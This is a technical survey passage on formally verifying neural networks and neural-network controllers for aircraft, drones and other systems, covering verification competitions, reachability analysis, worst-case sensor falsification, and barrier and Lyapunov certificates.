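VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them by proof. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

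The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allow changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image, within an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Yet the same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks, and the organisers of that benchmark had removed the images that a basic CROWN-like method could verify. No tool proved any property of a set of traffic-sign classifiers with around a million parameters each, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems. Parameter count is clearly a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many units are unstable for the box in question and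 how loosely the tool has to bound them.

The racing policies from Zurich and Delft have 256 and 192 hidden units, fewer than the 300 in the ACAS Xu networks, so size alone doesn't rule out checking one command. But they have about five or six times as many inputs, which makes dividing the input box into smaller ones far less practical.

In the 2026 report, a tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This result needs independent confirmation because ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark contains few known counterexamples that would expose a false proof. A program can give wrong answers even when the method it implements is sound, and other tools had errors too. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples, and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that its own developers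 designed to catch unsound verifiers.

### A wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) introduced a project by the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to verify an airborne wildfire detector. The detector uses two networks. The first picks out suspicious regions in infrared images, and the second compares two successive 25-by-25-pixel crops of a region and scores how likely it is that a fire has appeared. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) used α,β-CROWN to check this second network, which has 92,481 parameters.

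Refaeli and colleagues' first property is that a brighter fire should not lower the score. To check it, they put an extra layer in front of the network that multiplies a fixed fire pattern by one number, s, and adds the result to a recorded background. The verifier then only has to consider values of s between 1 and 2. If it let every number in a 1,250-number crop vary, it would also cover many images that have nothing to do with brightness. The verifier settled all 2,011 checks, taking just under four minutes each on average. The property held in 1,134 and failed in 877, or 44 percent. A failure means that some brighter fire scores below the original one, though its score may still be high enough to trigger the alarm.

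The second property is closer to what an operator needs. It requires the score to stay above the threshold wherever the fire falls within a pixel, for any blur within manufacturing tolerances and any intensity in the operating range. It lets four numbers vary instead of one, and it was much harder to check. The tool proved 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and reached the four-hour limit on 1,251. The paper describes 1,698 of these checks in its set-up, but its results add up to 2,011. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average and proofs more than two hours. The paper's average of 2,188 seconds for all checks counts each timeout as zero. Counting timeouts as four hours would raise it to about three hours.

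Those 548 proofs also depend on a second network, which Refaeli and colleagues trained to imitate the manufacturer's blur function because the verifier cannot process some of that function's operations. The imitation's errors on test data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but nobody has yet proved a limit on them for every possible blur, and the researchers leave this for future work. Neither property involves an attacker, but the approach would also suit some attacks, because a few physical quantities often describe an attacker's capabilities better than a separate limit on every pixel does. Separate limits can allow combinations of readings that could never occur together, and these cause false alarms in verification.

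### One decision at a time

The competition and the wildfire project both check a network's output for one input or one box of inputs. For ACAS Xu, a proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close does not show that the turn it advises instead is in the right direction, or that this turn and the ones after it will keep the aircraft apart. Showing that requires a closed-loop calculation that models the motion of both aircraft.

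The one-axis drone has the same problem. On its own, the limit |u| ≤ 1.3 allows a drone at 1 m to fly outward at 1.3 m/s. With the wind behind it, the drone would reach 1.15 m in a tenth of a second. Its reading could then be as high as 1.45 m, which is outside the box the verifier used to compute the limit.

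## Following the closed loop forward in time

The remedy is to recompute the limit on the command at every step, using the readings that are possible at that step. Researchers call this forward reachability. It begins with the set of starting states X₀ and repeats four operations:

1. Widen the set of states by the attack, which gives the set of possible readings.
2. Bound the commands that the policy could issue for those readings, using a verifier such as CROWN.
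3. Push the set of states through the aircraft model, allowing every command within the bounds and every disturbance in W.
4. Check that the resulting set lies inside S, and start again from it.

If every set through step T lies inside S, the guarantee holds up to time T. Most aircraft models are differential equations, so a tool for a realistic aircraft also has to enclose the states between commands.

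### How looseness builds up

Any of these operations may add states that the aircraft cannot reach, and the next round treats the additions as real. The one-axis drone shows how quickly this can ruin a proof. Suppose the drone is within b metres of its target. A verifier that keeps only a box for each quantity knows that the reading is at most b + 0.3 in size, and so is the command. It must then allow for a drone at b that flies outward at b + 0.3 m/s with the wind behind it:

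b⁺ = b + 0.1(b + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1.1b + 0.05

Starting from 1 m, this gives 1.15, 1.32, 1.50, 1.70, 1.92 and 2.16 m. The verifier reports a possible violation at step 6, although the real drone never gets farther out than 1 m. The bound grows because the boxes don't record that the policy commands b + 0.3 m/s in the positive direction only when the drone is at −b, where that command takes it back towards the target.

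CROWN's linear bounds keep part of it. For readings of up to b + 0.3 in size, they give u ≤ −(0.5 + α)y + 0.5(b + 0.3), where α is again the slope that the verifier chooses. Putting y = x + δ into this bound and taking the worst case gives

b⁺ = b + 0.1(0.5 + 0.3α − αb).

| How the verifier bounds the command | Next worst deviation | Result, starting from 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 1.1b + 0.05 | passes 2 m at step 6 |
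| Linear bounds, α = 0 | b + 0.05 | reaches 2 m at step 20, then passes it |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.95b + 0.065 | tends to 1.3 m |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.9b + 0.08 | tends to 0.8 m |
| Linear bounds, split at y = 0 | 0.9b + 0.05 | tends to 0.5 m, the true value |

The slope α = 1 gave the loosest limit on the command alone, but it gives the tightest of the three limits on the next position. A verifier that tunes its slopes to bound the command can therefore miss a proof that it would have found by tuning them to bound the next state. As before, splitting at y = 0 removes the looseness.

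Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, say it is well known that joining a network verifier directly to an existing reachability tool can give overly conservative results. Their own method still produces boxes, but with little computation. It builds a system with twice as many states, one copy of the states for the lower ends of the box and one for the upper ends. A single simulation of this larger system encloses every flight of the original, which leaves time to divide the starting set and treat each piece separately.

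In more than one dimension, boxes have a further weakness, called the wrapping effect. If the dynamics rotate a square of possible states by 45 degrees without changing its size, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the tool continues from that box, another 45 degrees makes the box twice as wide as the original, although the true set is again an upright square of the original size. Shorter steps make this worse. In ninety steps of one degree each, the box grows to about 4.7 times the original width.

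### Other shapes, and smaller pieces

A zonotope is a set of the form c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + …, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each ξ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. In the plane it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. It can rotate without growing, and two quantities can share the same ξ, which preserves the link between them. For the one-axis drone, write the starting position as ξ₁, the false reading as 0.3ξ₂ and the wind as 0.2ξ₃. If the tool knows that u = −y, then

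x⁺ = ξ₁ + 0.1(−ξ₁ − 0.3ξ₂ + 0.2ξ₃) = 0.9ξ₁ − 0.03ξ₂ + 0.02ξ₃.

The largest value is 0.95, which is exact. The position and the command both contain ξ₁, so the two partly cancel.

Zonotopes lose precision in two ways. An unstable ReLU unit is not linear over its input range, so the tool replaces it with a straight line plus a new unknown for the error. For the one-axis policy, this leads to the same growth as α = 0.5 in the table. The number of unknowns also rises with every step, so tools periodically merge the smallest ones into a box, which discards the dependencies between variables that those unknowns recorded.

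Straight lines also fit curved dynamics poorly. A Taylor model instead describes the state as a polynomial in its starting values, plus a small interval that contains the remaining error. For example, an aeroplane's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading θ. For headings within 0.5 radians of zero, replacing sin θ with θ leaves an error of up to about 0.02, while θ − θ³/6 leaves less than 0.0003. Polynomial zonotopes offer a similar benefit because they include products of the unknowns, which let the set have curved sides.

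Splitting the starting set helps because all of these approximations are tighter on small sets, but the number of pieces multiplies with every extra dimension, as it does for a network's inputs. Splitting also doesn't always work. Even if the one-axis drone starts at a single known point, which is the limit of ever finer splitting, the box calculation passes 2 m at step 17. The attack and the wind widen the set at every step, and the boxes magnify the added width by 10 percent a step. The tool would have to split again during the flight, which would multiply the number of pieces further.

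### What the tools proved about aircraft in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems with neural-network controllers, all run on the same computer. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses boxes and polytopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models. JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the motion.

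One problem involves a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its network has three layers of 64 units and updates its commands ten times a second. Over five seconds, the quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its three position and three velocity values can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 3,466 seconds, after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach failed on the full problem and succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was 100 times narrower, which reduced the volume of the starting set to a trillionth of the original.

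The benchmark quadrotor's network is about the same size as the Delft racing policy, which also has three layers of 64 units. But the Delft drone receives 2,500 commands in five seconds of flight, compared with 50 in the benchmark, and the calculated bounds can loosen with each command. Most of the tools already failed on a problem in which a cart balances a pole, with a command every 0.02 seconds. CORA solved it only after shrinking every starting range to 40 percent of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high command rate caused the difficulty.

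Three tools proved that a model aeroplane's controller is unsafe. The aeroplane had to keep its sideways position and its three attitude angles between −1 and 1 for two seconds. Its speeds and angles could start anywhere from 0 to 1. When they all start at 1, the sideways position leaves the allowed range within 0.7 seconds. The tools took two to seven seconds to find this counterexample. The result is weak evidence about real aeroplanes, because the model sets both mass and gravity to 1 and some of the permitted starts are already at the limit.

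VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system, advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or hold. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. In the competition, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descends at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten steps. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with an advisory. The original requirement covers every choice, but the tools checked only two fixed strategies, always taking the middle acceleration or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

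| Initial descent (ft/s) | Always the middle acceleration | Always the acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

No advisory could have met the requirement in the two fastest descents, so those failures are not evidence against the networks. Even with the model's strongest upward acceleration, a third of gravity, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds if it was descending at 25.5 feet per second, and 93 feet above it if it was descending at 28.5 feet per second. The failures are also not near-collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. The descent at 22.5 feet per second is more useful, because its result depends on a pilot's choice that the networks do not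 control.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little room for error, because its fastest member moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403 m/s. A set 2 percent too large breaks the limit immediately. JuliaReach found a proof with the starting speeds halved.

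The model's timing can also change the verification result. Three tools proved that a swinging pendulum's controller meets its requirement when the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and it found a violation.

All these controllers receive the true state, so none of the proofs covers a false reading. Adding the attack requires only the first of the four operations, but a bounded perturbation of all 12 quadrotor readings introduces 12 new unknowns at every step, or 600 over the five seconds. The tool must either track them all or merge them and lose precision.

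### Working backward from a collision

The earlier checks on ACAS Xu covered one decision at a time. Its neural networks take up about 3 megabytes and replace lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that there was no proof that these networks prevent collisions from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022) looked for such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

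An encounter can begin in a great many ways, but collisions occupy a small set of states, those in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Bak and Tran therefore used backward reachability, which starts from the collisions and finds the earlier states that could have led to them. They divide the collision states into small pieces. For each piece and a given last command, the motion over one second is linear, so they can calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been a second before. They keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued that command, and repeat. If no earlier states remain, the piece is unreachable. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

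Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs. They can then determine which command the networks would have issued by running them on each input, without having to verify the networks themselves. This works for a network of any size or complexity, provided that it has few input variables. The proof applies only to a system that also rounds its inputs in flight.

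Bak and Tran showed that the rounded system was unsafe, then refined the grid until they found collisions that also occur without rounding. The same early-prototype networks that pass most of the standard checks can therefore steer an aircraft into a collision even when its sensors are perfect. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. That proof has a gap because it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft at the highest permitted speeds can get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot collision zone between checks. The gap does not affect the collisions found earlier.

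### The smallest attack that causes a failure

An engineer who has no bound ε to start from can instead ask how much falsification the controller can tolerate. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for controllers that choose from a short list of actions, as ACAS Xu does.

Their method builds a tree of possible flights, with one branch from each state for each action. It labels every branch with the smallest change to the reading that makes the network choose that action, which it finds by calling a network verifier repeatedly with larger or smaller boxes. The network's normal choice has a label of zero. The search always extends the branch with the smallest label, and it stops when a flight reaches an unsafe state. The largest label along that flight is the smallest change an attacker must be able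 to make to cause an unsafe flight. Any unsafe flight that needed less would consist entirely of branches with smaller labels, so the search would have found it earlier.

Stopping the search early still gives a guarantee. If every unexplored branch requires an error of at least 0.4 percent, smaller errors cannot cause a failure from that starting state within the permitted number of steps.

Krish and colleagues tested four systems and measured the errors as a percentage of each variable's range. Their abstract puts the errors that cause failure at under 1 percent, but the figures in the text vary more. The smallest for ACAS Xu was 0.63 percent, or about 2.3 degrees for an angle. They held the speeds fixed and counted only encounters that were safe with true readings, so the collisions that Bak and Tran found do not reduce this figure to zero. A controller balancing a pole on a cart failed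 at 1.6 percent in one comparison, while an aircraft rejoining a formation tolerated up to 7.1 percent, or just under 100 feet. The fourth system, a simulated lunar lander, crashed from many starting states even without errors.

Each of these guarantees covers a single state. Krish and colleagues searched for the most vulnerable states by sampling. For ACAS Xu, their sampling method usually settled on 0.65 percent and missed the lower value of 0.63 percent, so there may be a more vulnerable state that nobody tried.

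A failed attack can make a controller look safer than it is. On the cart and pole, two published attack methods succeeded only when sensor errors reached 13.2 and 14.7 percent. A tester who relied on them would have thought the controller could tolerate eight or nine times the error it really can. A third method, which trains a second network to generate the attacks, succeeded at 1.65 percent, close to the true limit.

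None of the failures came from a single false reading, and most of the failed ACAS Xu and formation flights needed errors on more than three quarters of the steps. The tree grows too fast for long flights, so Krish and colleagues stopped at 15 steps for the cart and 30 for the lander. The method also requires discrete actions, so they gave the formation aircraft 16 combinations of rudder and throttle. When they replayed the resulting false readings against the original controller, which can choose any value, the two aircraft came close but did not collide. The method therefore suits a system that issues advisories but is a poor match for the Delft drone, whose motor commands vary continuously.

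### A safety margin for every state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability handles continuous commands, and it also works backward from failure. It calculates a number for every state, called the value V(x), instead of carrying a set of states. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the edge of the failure region, negative inside it. V(x) is the smallest l that the worst disturbances and false readings can force before time T when the aircraft starts at x. If V(x) is positive, an aircraft starting at x stays out of the failure region until time T.

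The calculation starts at the end, where the value is simply l(x), and works back one step at a time:

Vₜ(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest Vₜ₊₁(x⁺) that any allowed w and δ can produce.

For the one-axis drone, l(x) = 2 − |x|. Over a long flight, the value tends to 2 − max(|x|, 0.5). A drone that starts at 1 m stays at least 1 m from the limit, and one that starts at the target stays at least 1.5 m away. The same calculation gives the most damaging false reading in each state, so when the drone is unsafe, the calculation also produces the attack.

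In continuous time, the step becomes a differential equation. Its main term is the fastest rate at which the attacker can reduce the margin:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

Here ∇V is the direction in which the value rises most steeply, d is the disturbance and e is the error in the state estimate. The traditional version lets the controller pick the best command for the true state, which is impossible when readings are false. RoVer-CoRe, the method of Lin and colleagues, fixes the policy in advance, so the minimum is taken only over d, which represents the weather, and e, which the attacker controls. For a simple controller, this minimum has an exact formula. For a network, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands at each state, and the method assumes that the attacker can produce any command within those bounds.

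The steering rule for the aeroplane that taxis by camera is simple enough for the exact formula, and computing one value function on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states took at most two seconds. Lin and colleagues could therefore check many versions of the rule, and they found settings that are safe under error bounds at which the original rule fails. The calculation also showed why some settings fail. A controller that reacts too strongly to the aeroplane's sideways position can overcorrect and leave the runway, and one that reacts too strongly to heading can drift off while its readings indicate that the aeroplane is aligned with the centreline.

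The rover that drives in the dark uses a network trained to imitate a conventional controller. Calculating the network's command bounds took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and calculating the value function took another 20 seconds. The calculation found more unsafe states for the network than for the controller it imitated. Some of the extra states are real, because the imitation is imperfect, and some come from loose bounds, but the calculation cannot separate the two. Lin and colleagues also used the result to calculate, for each state, how long the rover can drive in the dark before its growing position error could lead to a collision. The rover switches its headlights on just before then.

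In one test, RoVer-CoRe and NNV, an established tool that carries sets from step to step, each had to find every state from which a rover could hit a single obstacle, given position errors of up to 0.5 m in each direction and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's over half a second, and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The growing ratio is consistent with the wrapping effect, since NNV enclosed its sets in a box after every step. Without the boxes, NNV's set was still about twice as large after one second, and the number of sets became too great to continue. NNV also took about 15 minutes, compared with 27 seconds for RoVer-CoRe, but NNV ran on CPUs and RoVer-CoRe on a graphics card.

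This test suits the newer method because the rover has only three state variables. A grid avoids the wrapping effect but introduces an error between grid points. The error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but a strict proof would need a limit on it. The size of the grid is a more serious obstacle. The 30-minute calculation covered 100 values for each of the three state variables and for time, or 100 million points. With the same spacing, the competition quadrotor's 12 state variables would require 10²⁴ points even without time. Bounding the network at all of them would take more than 500 billion years at the rover's rate.

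## Proving safety for unlimited time

A quadrotor has too many states to cover with a grid, and methods that carry sets of states forward in time stop at a chosen time T. They don't show what happens afterwards, even if the aircraft seems to have settled. For example, with a reading error of up to 1.803 m, a proof that the one-axis drone stays safe for five seconds would be correct, yet the drone could pass the 2 m limit after 5.6 seconds.

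### One step that covers all the others

Finding an invariant set makes it possible to prove safety for unlimited time by checking only one step. If the one-axis drone is within b metres of its target, it is within 0.9b + 0.05 metres one step later. That is no more than b whenever b is at least 0.5, so a drone that starts within 1 m is still within 1 m after one step. The bound does not depend on time, so the same argument applies to every later step.

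For a reading error of up to ε, the condition becomes

0.9b + 0.1(0.2 + ε) ≤ b, or b ≥ 0.2 + ε.

Setting b = 2 gives ε ≤ 1.8, so the 2 m limit holds indefinitely if the reading error never exceeds 1.8 m. This bound is exact for this policy and this wind, because any larger error would let the attacker push a drone over the limit once it is at 2 m.

Real aircraft need sets with more complicated shapes, because the safe set is rarely invariant. A drone 1 m from a wall is still in the safe set, but if it is approaching at 5 m/s and can brake at no more than 10 m/s², it needs 1.25 m to stop and will hit the wall. The invariant set has to exclude such states, so its edge depends on both position and speed. Engineers describe the set with a function of the state.

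### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function B gives every state a number, and the states with B(x) ≥ 0 form the invariant set. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state in X₀.
2. B(x) < 0 for every state outside the safe set S.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x⁺) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w in W and every falsification δ in D, where x⁺ = f(x, π(h(x, δ)), w).

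The attack enters through the third condition. For the one-axis drone, B(x) = 2 − |x| works, since

B(x⁺) ≥ 0.9B(x) + 0.1(1.8 − ε),

and the right side cannot be negative while ε is at most 1.8. In continuous time there is no next step, so the third condition limits the rate at which B changes: ∇B · f + γB(x) ≥ 0 for some positive γ. Deep inside the set B may fall quickly, but at the edge, where B = 0, it may not fall at all.

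A Lyapunov function V resembles energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each step must shrink it:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

If this inequality holds wherever V(x) < ρ, those states form an invariant set, because V never rises. Engineers who check the inequality only inside a box must also check that no step leaves the box. The inequality also proves that the aircraft returns to its target, which a barrier function does not. The states from which it returns make up the region of attraction.

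Persistent false readings make the Lyapunov inequality fail near the target. With V = |x|, the one-axis drone satisfies only V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.05, and an attacker can push a drone from the target to 0.05 m away. We can still prove that V shrinks until it falls below some level and then stays below it. For example, a drone that starts 1 m from the target is within 0.6 m after 1.6 seconds and never leaves that range.

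The verifier bounds only a single step, so looseness in its bounds cannot build up over time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the policy, the aircraft model and the certificate (the function V or B) can form one chain of operations, which α,β-CROWN bounds as if it were a single network. Verification is still difficult because the inequality must hold at every state in the region, including many that no flight would visit, and each reading the attacker can shift adds another input range for the verifier to divide.

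### Training the policy and its certificate together

For a neural network, nobody can write down V by hand as for the one-axis drone. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the policy and V at the same time. They build V so that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its adjustable numbers are, which leaves only the shrinking condition to learn. Their loop runs as follows:

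1. Search a box of states for those where V fails to shrink or the next state leaves the box, moving each trial state in the direction that makes the violation worse.
2. Add these counterexamples to the training set.
3. Adjust the policy and V to reduce the violations on all the counterexamples collected so far, with a bonus for enlarging the region where V < ρ.
4. When the search stops finding counterexamples, run the verifier, and repeat with different values of ρ to find the largest it can prove.

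The search checks states directly, whether or not a flight would reach them. For example, the faulty one-axis policy flies outward when the reading exceeds 0.6 m. Ordinary flights almost never go that far, but a search over all positions immediately finds that a drone at 1.9 m moves to 2.09 m. Earlier systems called an exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the search, which takes less computation, was enough for training, so the verifier has to run only afterwards.

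Yang and colleagues also relaxed what the verifier must prove. Earlier methods required V to shrink throughout the box and then kept only the largest region V < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require V to shrink only where V < ρ, and they let that region reach the sides of the box. In their two-dimensional example, which moves by the same rule as the one-axis drone without wind or attack, the older method verifies a circle of area 3.14, while theirs verifies the whole square of area 4. For their planar quadrotor, the older condition was impossible to meet, because the search always found violations somewhere in the box.

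### Proofs that cover very little

A successful verification can be of little use if the proven region is tiny. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that training can meet the condition trivially by making V large everywhere, so that hardly any state satisfies V < ρ. They therefore penalise small regions. They also train on small boxes of states, reducing a proven upper bound on the violation across each box, whereas Yang and colleagues reduce the violation at individual states. The table compares the share of the searched box that each method proved, calculated from the volumes that Shi and colleagues report.

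| System | State variables in the proof | Training on counterexamples | Training on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, state known | 2 | 42%, 33 seconds | 88%, 1.8 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path, state known | 2 | 51%, 39 seconds | 58%, 3 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 27%, 94 seconds | 52%, 5.3 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | about 0.1%, 1.1 hours | about 1%, 49 seconds |
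| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 hours | 0.1%, 0.8 hours |

The times are for verification only. Training the lidar quadrotor took 7.5 minutes with the first method and two hours with the second. Its verification examined 2.7 billion boxes and finished when the verifier started from the boxes already divided during training, but ran out of time after 12 hours without them.

The shares in the last row make the proven regions seem narrower than they are, because volume shrinks quickly in eight dimensions. A box with the same volume as the region Yang and colleagues proved, and the same proportions as the searched box, would be 23 percent as wide as the searched box in each dimension. For the quadrotor's height, that is about 2 cm above or below the target, compared with about 4 cm for the newer result. These regions are still very small for an aircraft, though in simulation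 the first quadrotor also recovered from most states outside its proven region.

The policies are small too. The quadrotor's has two layers of 8 units, far fewer than the Delft racing policy.

Proofs also commonly fail at the target itself. V is zero there before and after the step, so the quantity that the verifier must show to be positive is exactly zero, and even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. One remedy is to leave out a small region around the target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* instead allows a tolerance of one millionth. If the verifier proved only that V(x⁺) − V(x) is below a millionth, V could rise by that much at every step, which at ten steps a second adds up to a total of 1 after about 28 hours. The tutorial's code has the verifier prove that V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) is below a millionth. V can then rise only while it is below 0.00001,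 so the error cannot accumulate.

A software bug can make a proof leave out more states than intended. Yang and colleagues found such a bug in the code of a 2023 method whose reported results included a proof for a six-variable model of an aircraft taking off vertically. The method was meant to skip states where all six variables were below 0.1. The code took the smallest of the six values instead of the largest, so it skipped every state where any variable was below 0.1. Since each variable ranged up to 1, those states made up 47 percent of the box. After the developers corrected the code, training on this model no longer succeeded. Shi and colleagues later obtained a proof for the same model, covering a little under 1 percent of their box.

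### When the policy sees only an estimate

A certificate for the true state does not prove that a policy acting on an estimate is safe. An estimator has memory, so the aircraft's next state depends on both its current state and the current estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore add the estimation error e = x̂ − x to the state, where x is the true state and x̂ is the estimate. The proof for the lidar quadrotor thus has eight variables: height, tilt, their rates of change, and the estimation error in each of these four.

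Their estimator, which control engineers call an observer, is partly a neural network φ:

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

The first term predicts the next state from the model. The other two correct the prediction using the gap between the actual reading y and the expected reading h(x̂), and they cancel when there is no gap. Yang and colleagues train φ along with the policy and V, which now depends on both x and e. When V shrinks to zero, the quadrotor reaches its target height and its estimate becomes correct.

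According to Yang and colleagues, this was the first formal proof of its kind for neural networks that control an aircraft model through an estimator. It does not cover an attack, because they assume that the lidar readings are exact and that only the starting state and the first estimate are uncertain. A constant false reading would generally stop e from shrinking to zero, so the inequality they proved would no longer hold.

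The one-axis drone shows what a proof with false readings involves. Give it an estimator that moves a fifth of the way towards each new reading, and let the policy act on the estimate:

x̂⁺ = x̂ + 0.1u + 0.2(y − x̂), with u = −x̂

The position and the error then follow

x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.1e + 0.1w

e⁺ = 0.8e + 0.2δ − 0.1w.

If the estimate starts within ε + 0.1 of the truth, the second equation implies that it stays there. The first equation then implies that the drone stays within ε + 0.3 of the target if it starts there. For ε = 0.3, the long-run worst case is 0.6 m, compared with 0.5 m without the estimator, and the largest error the drone can tolerate indefinitely falls from 1.8 m to 1.7 m. The estimator averages out random noise well, but it doesn't remove a constant false offset, and its estimate lags when there is wind it doesn't account for.

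*Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2022) proves safety under bounded errors in both the motion and the measurements. One of its methods uses an estimator whose error is known to be at most M. If B changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, then keeping B(x̂) at or above LM guarantees that B(x) is not negative. For the one-axis drone with ε = 0.3, M is 0.4 and L is 1, so keeping the estimate within 1.6 m of the target keeps the drone within 2 m. The controller chooses each command by solving a small optimisation problem, so there is no learned policy to verify. Agrawal and Panagou warn that an estimator and a controller designed separately may be unsafe together even without disturbances.

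Recent work on learned policies covers parts of this problem. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) require the set V ≤ ρ to be invariant under every disturbance up to a fixed size, and they search for the worst disturbance as well as the worst state during training. The disturbance can enter their equations anywhere, so it could represent false sensor readings of bounded size. In one comparison, their proven region was 78 times as large as that of an older technique that replaces the network's activation functions with quadratic constraints. An appendix to *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends its training method to controllers with memory that see only sensor outputs, but it assumes that the basic aircraft model is linear and the outputs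 are exact. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) tests its controller with noisy measurements in simulation and leaves formal guarantees under noise to later work.

### Checking only the edge, or only the decision

If B is itself a ReLU network, it divides the state space into pieces and is linear within each one, so its direction of steepest rise is constant there. In continuous time, a verifier only needs to check that B does not decrease when the system is on the edge of the invariant set. In 2023, Hongchao Zhang and colleagues verified such barrier functions exactly by listing the pieces that the edge passes through and checking each one. SEEV, a 2024 successor, also trains the network so that fewer pieces touch the edge.

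The one-axis barrier function is a small ReLU network, since 2 − |x| = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). It has two linear pieces, and its edge is the two points x = 2 and x = −2. At x = 2, the drone flies inward at 2 − ε m/s or faster and the wind pushes outward at 0.2 m/s at most, which again gives a tolerance of 1.8 m. With more dimensions, the edge also crosses the joins between pieces, where the slope of B jumps, and the verifier must check extra conditions there. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies CROWN-style bounds to neural barrier functions instead.

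Control engineers sometimes already know an invariant set, and the network's designers can reuse their proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state. A proof assistant can check that every controller obeying the envelope is safe forever, using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. Software then turns the envelope into a formula that relates states to permitted commands. The designers must still verify that the network's command satisfies this formula at every state in the invariant set, which requires checking only one decision at a time.

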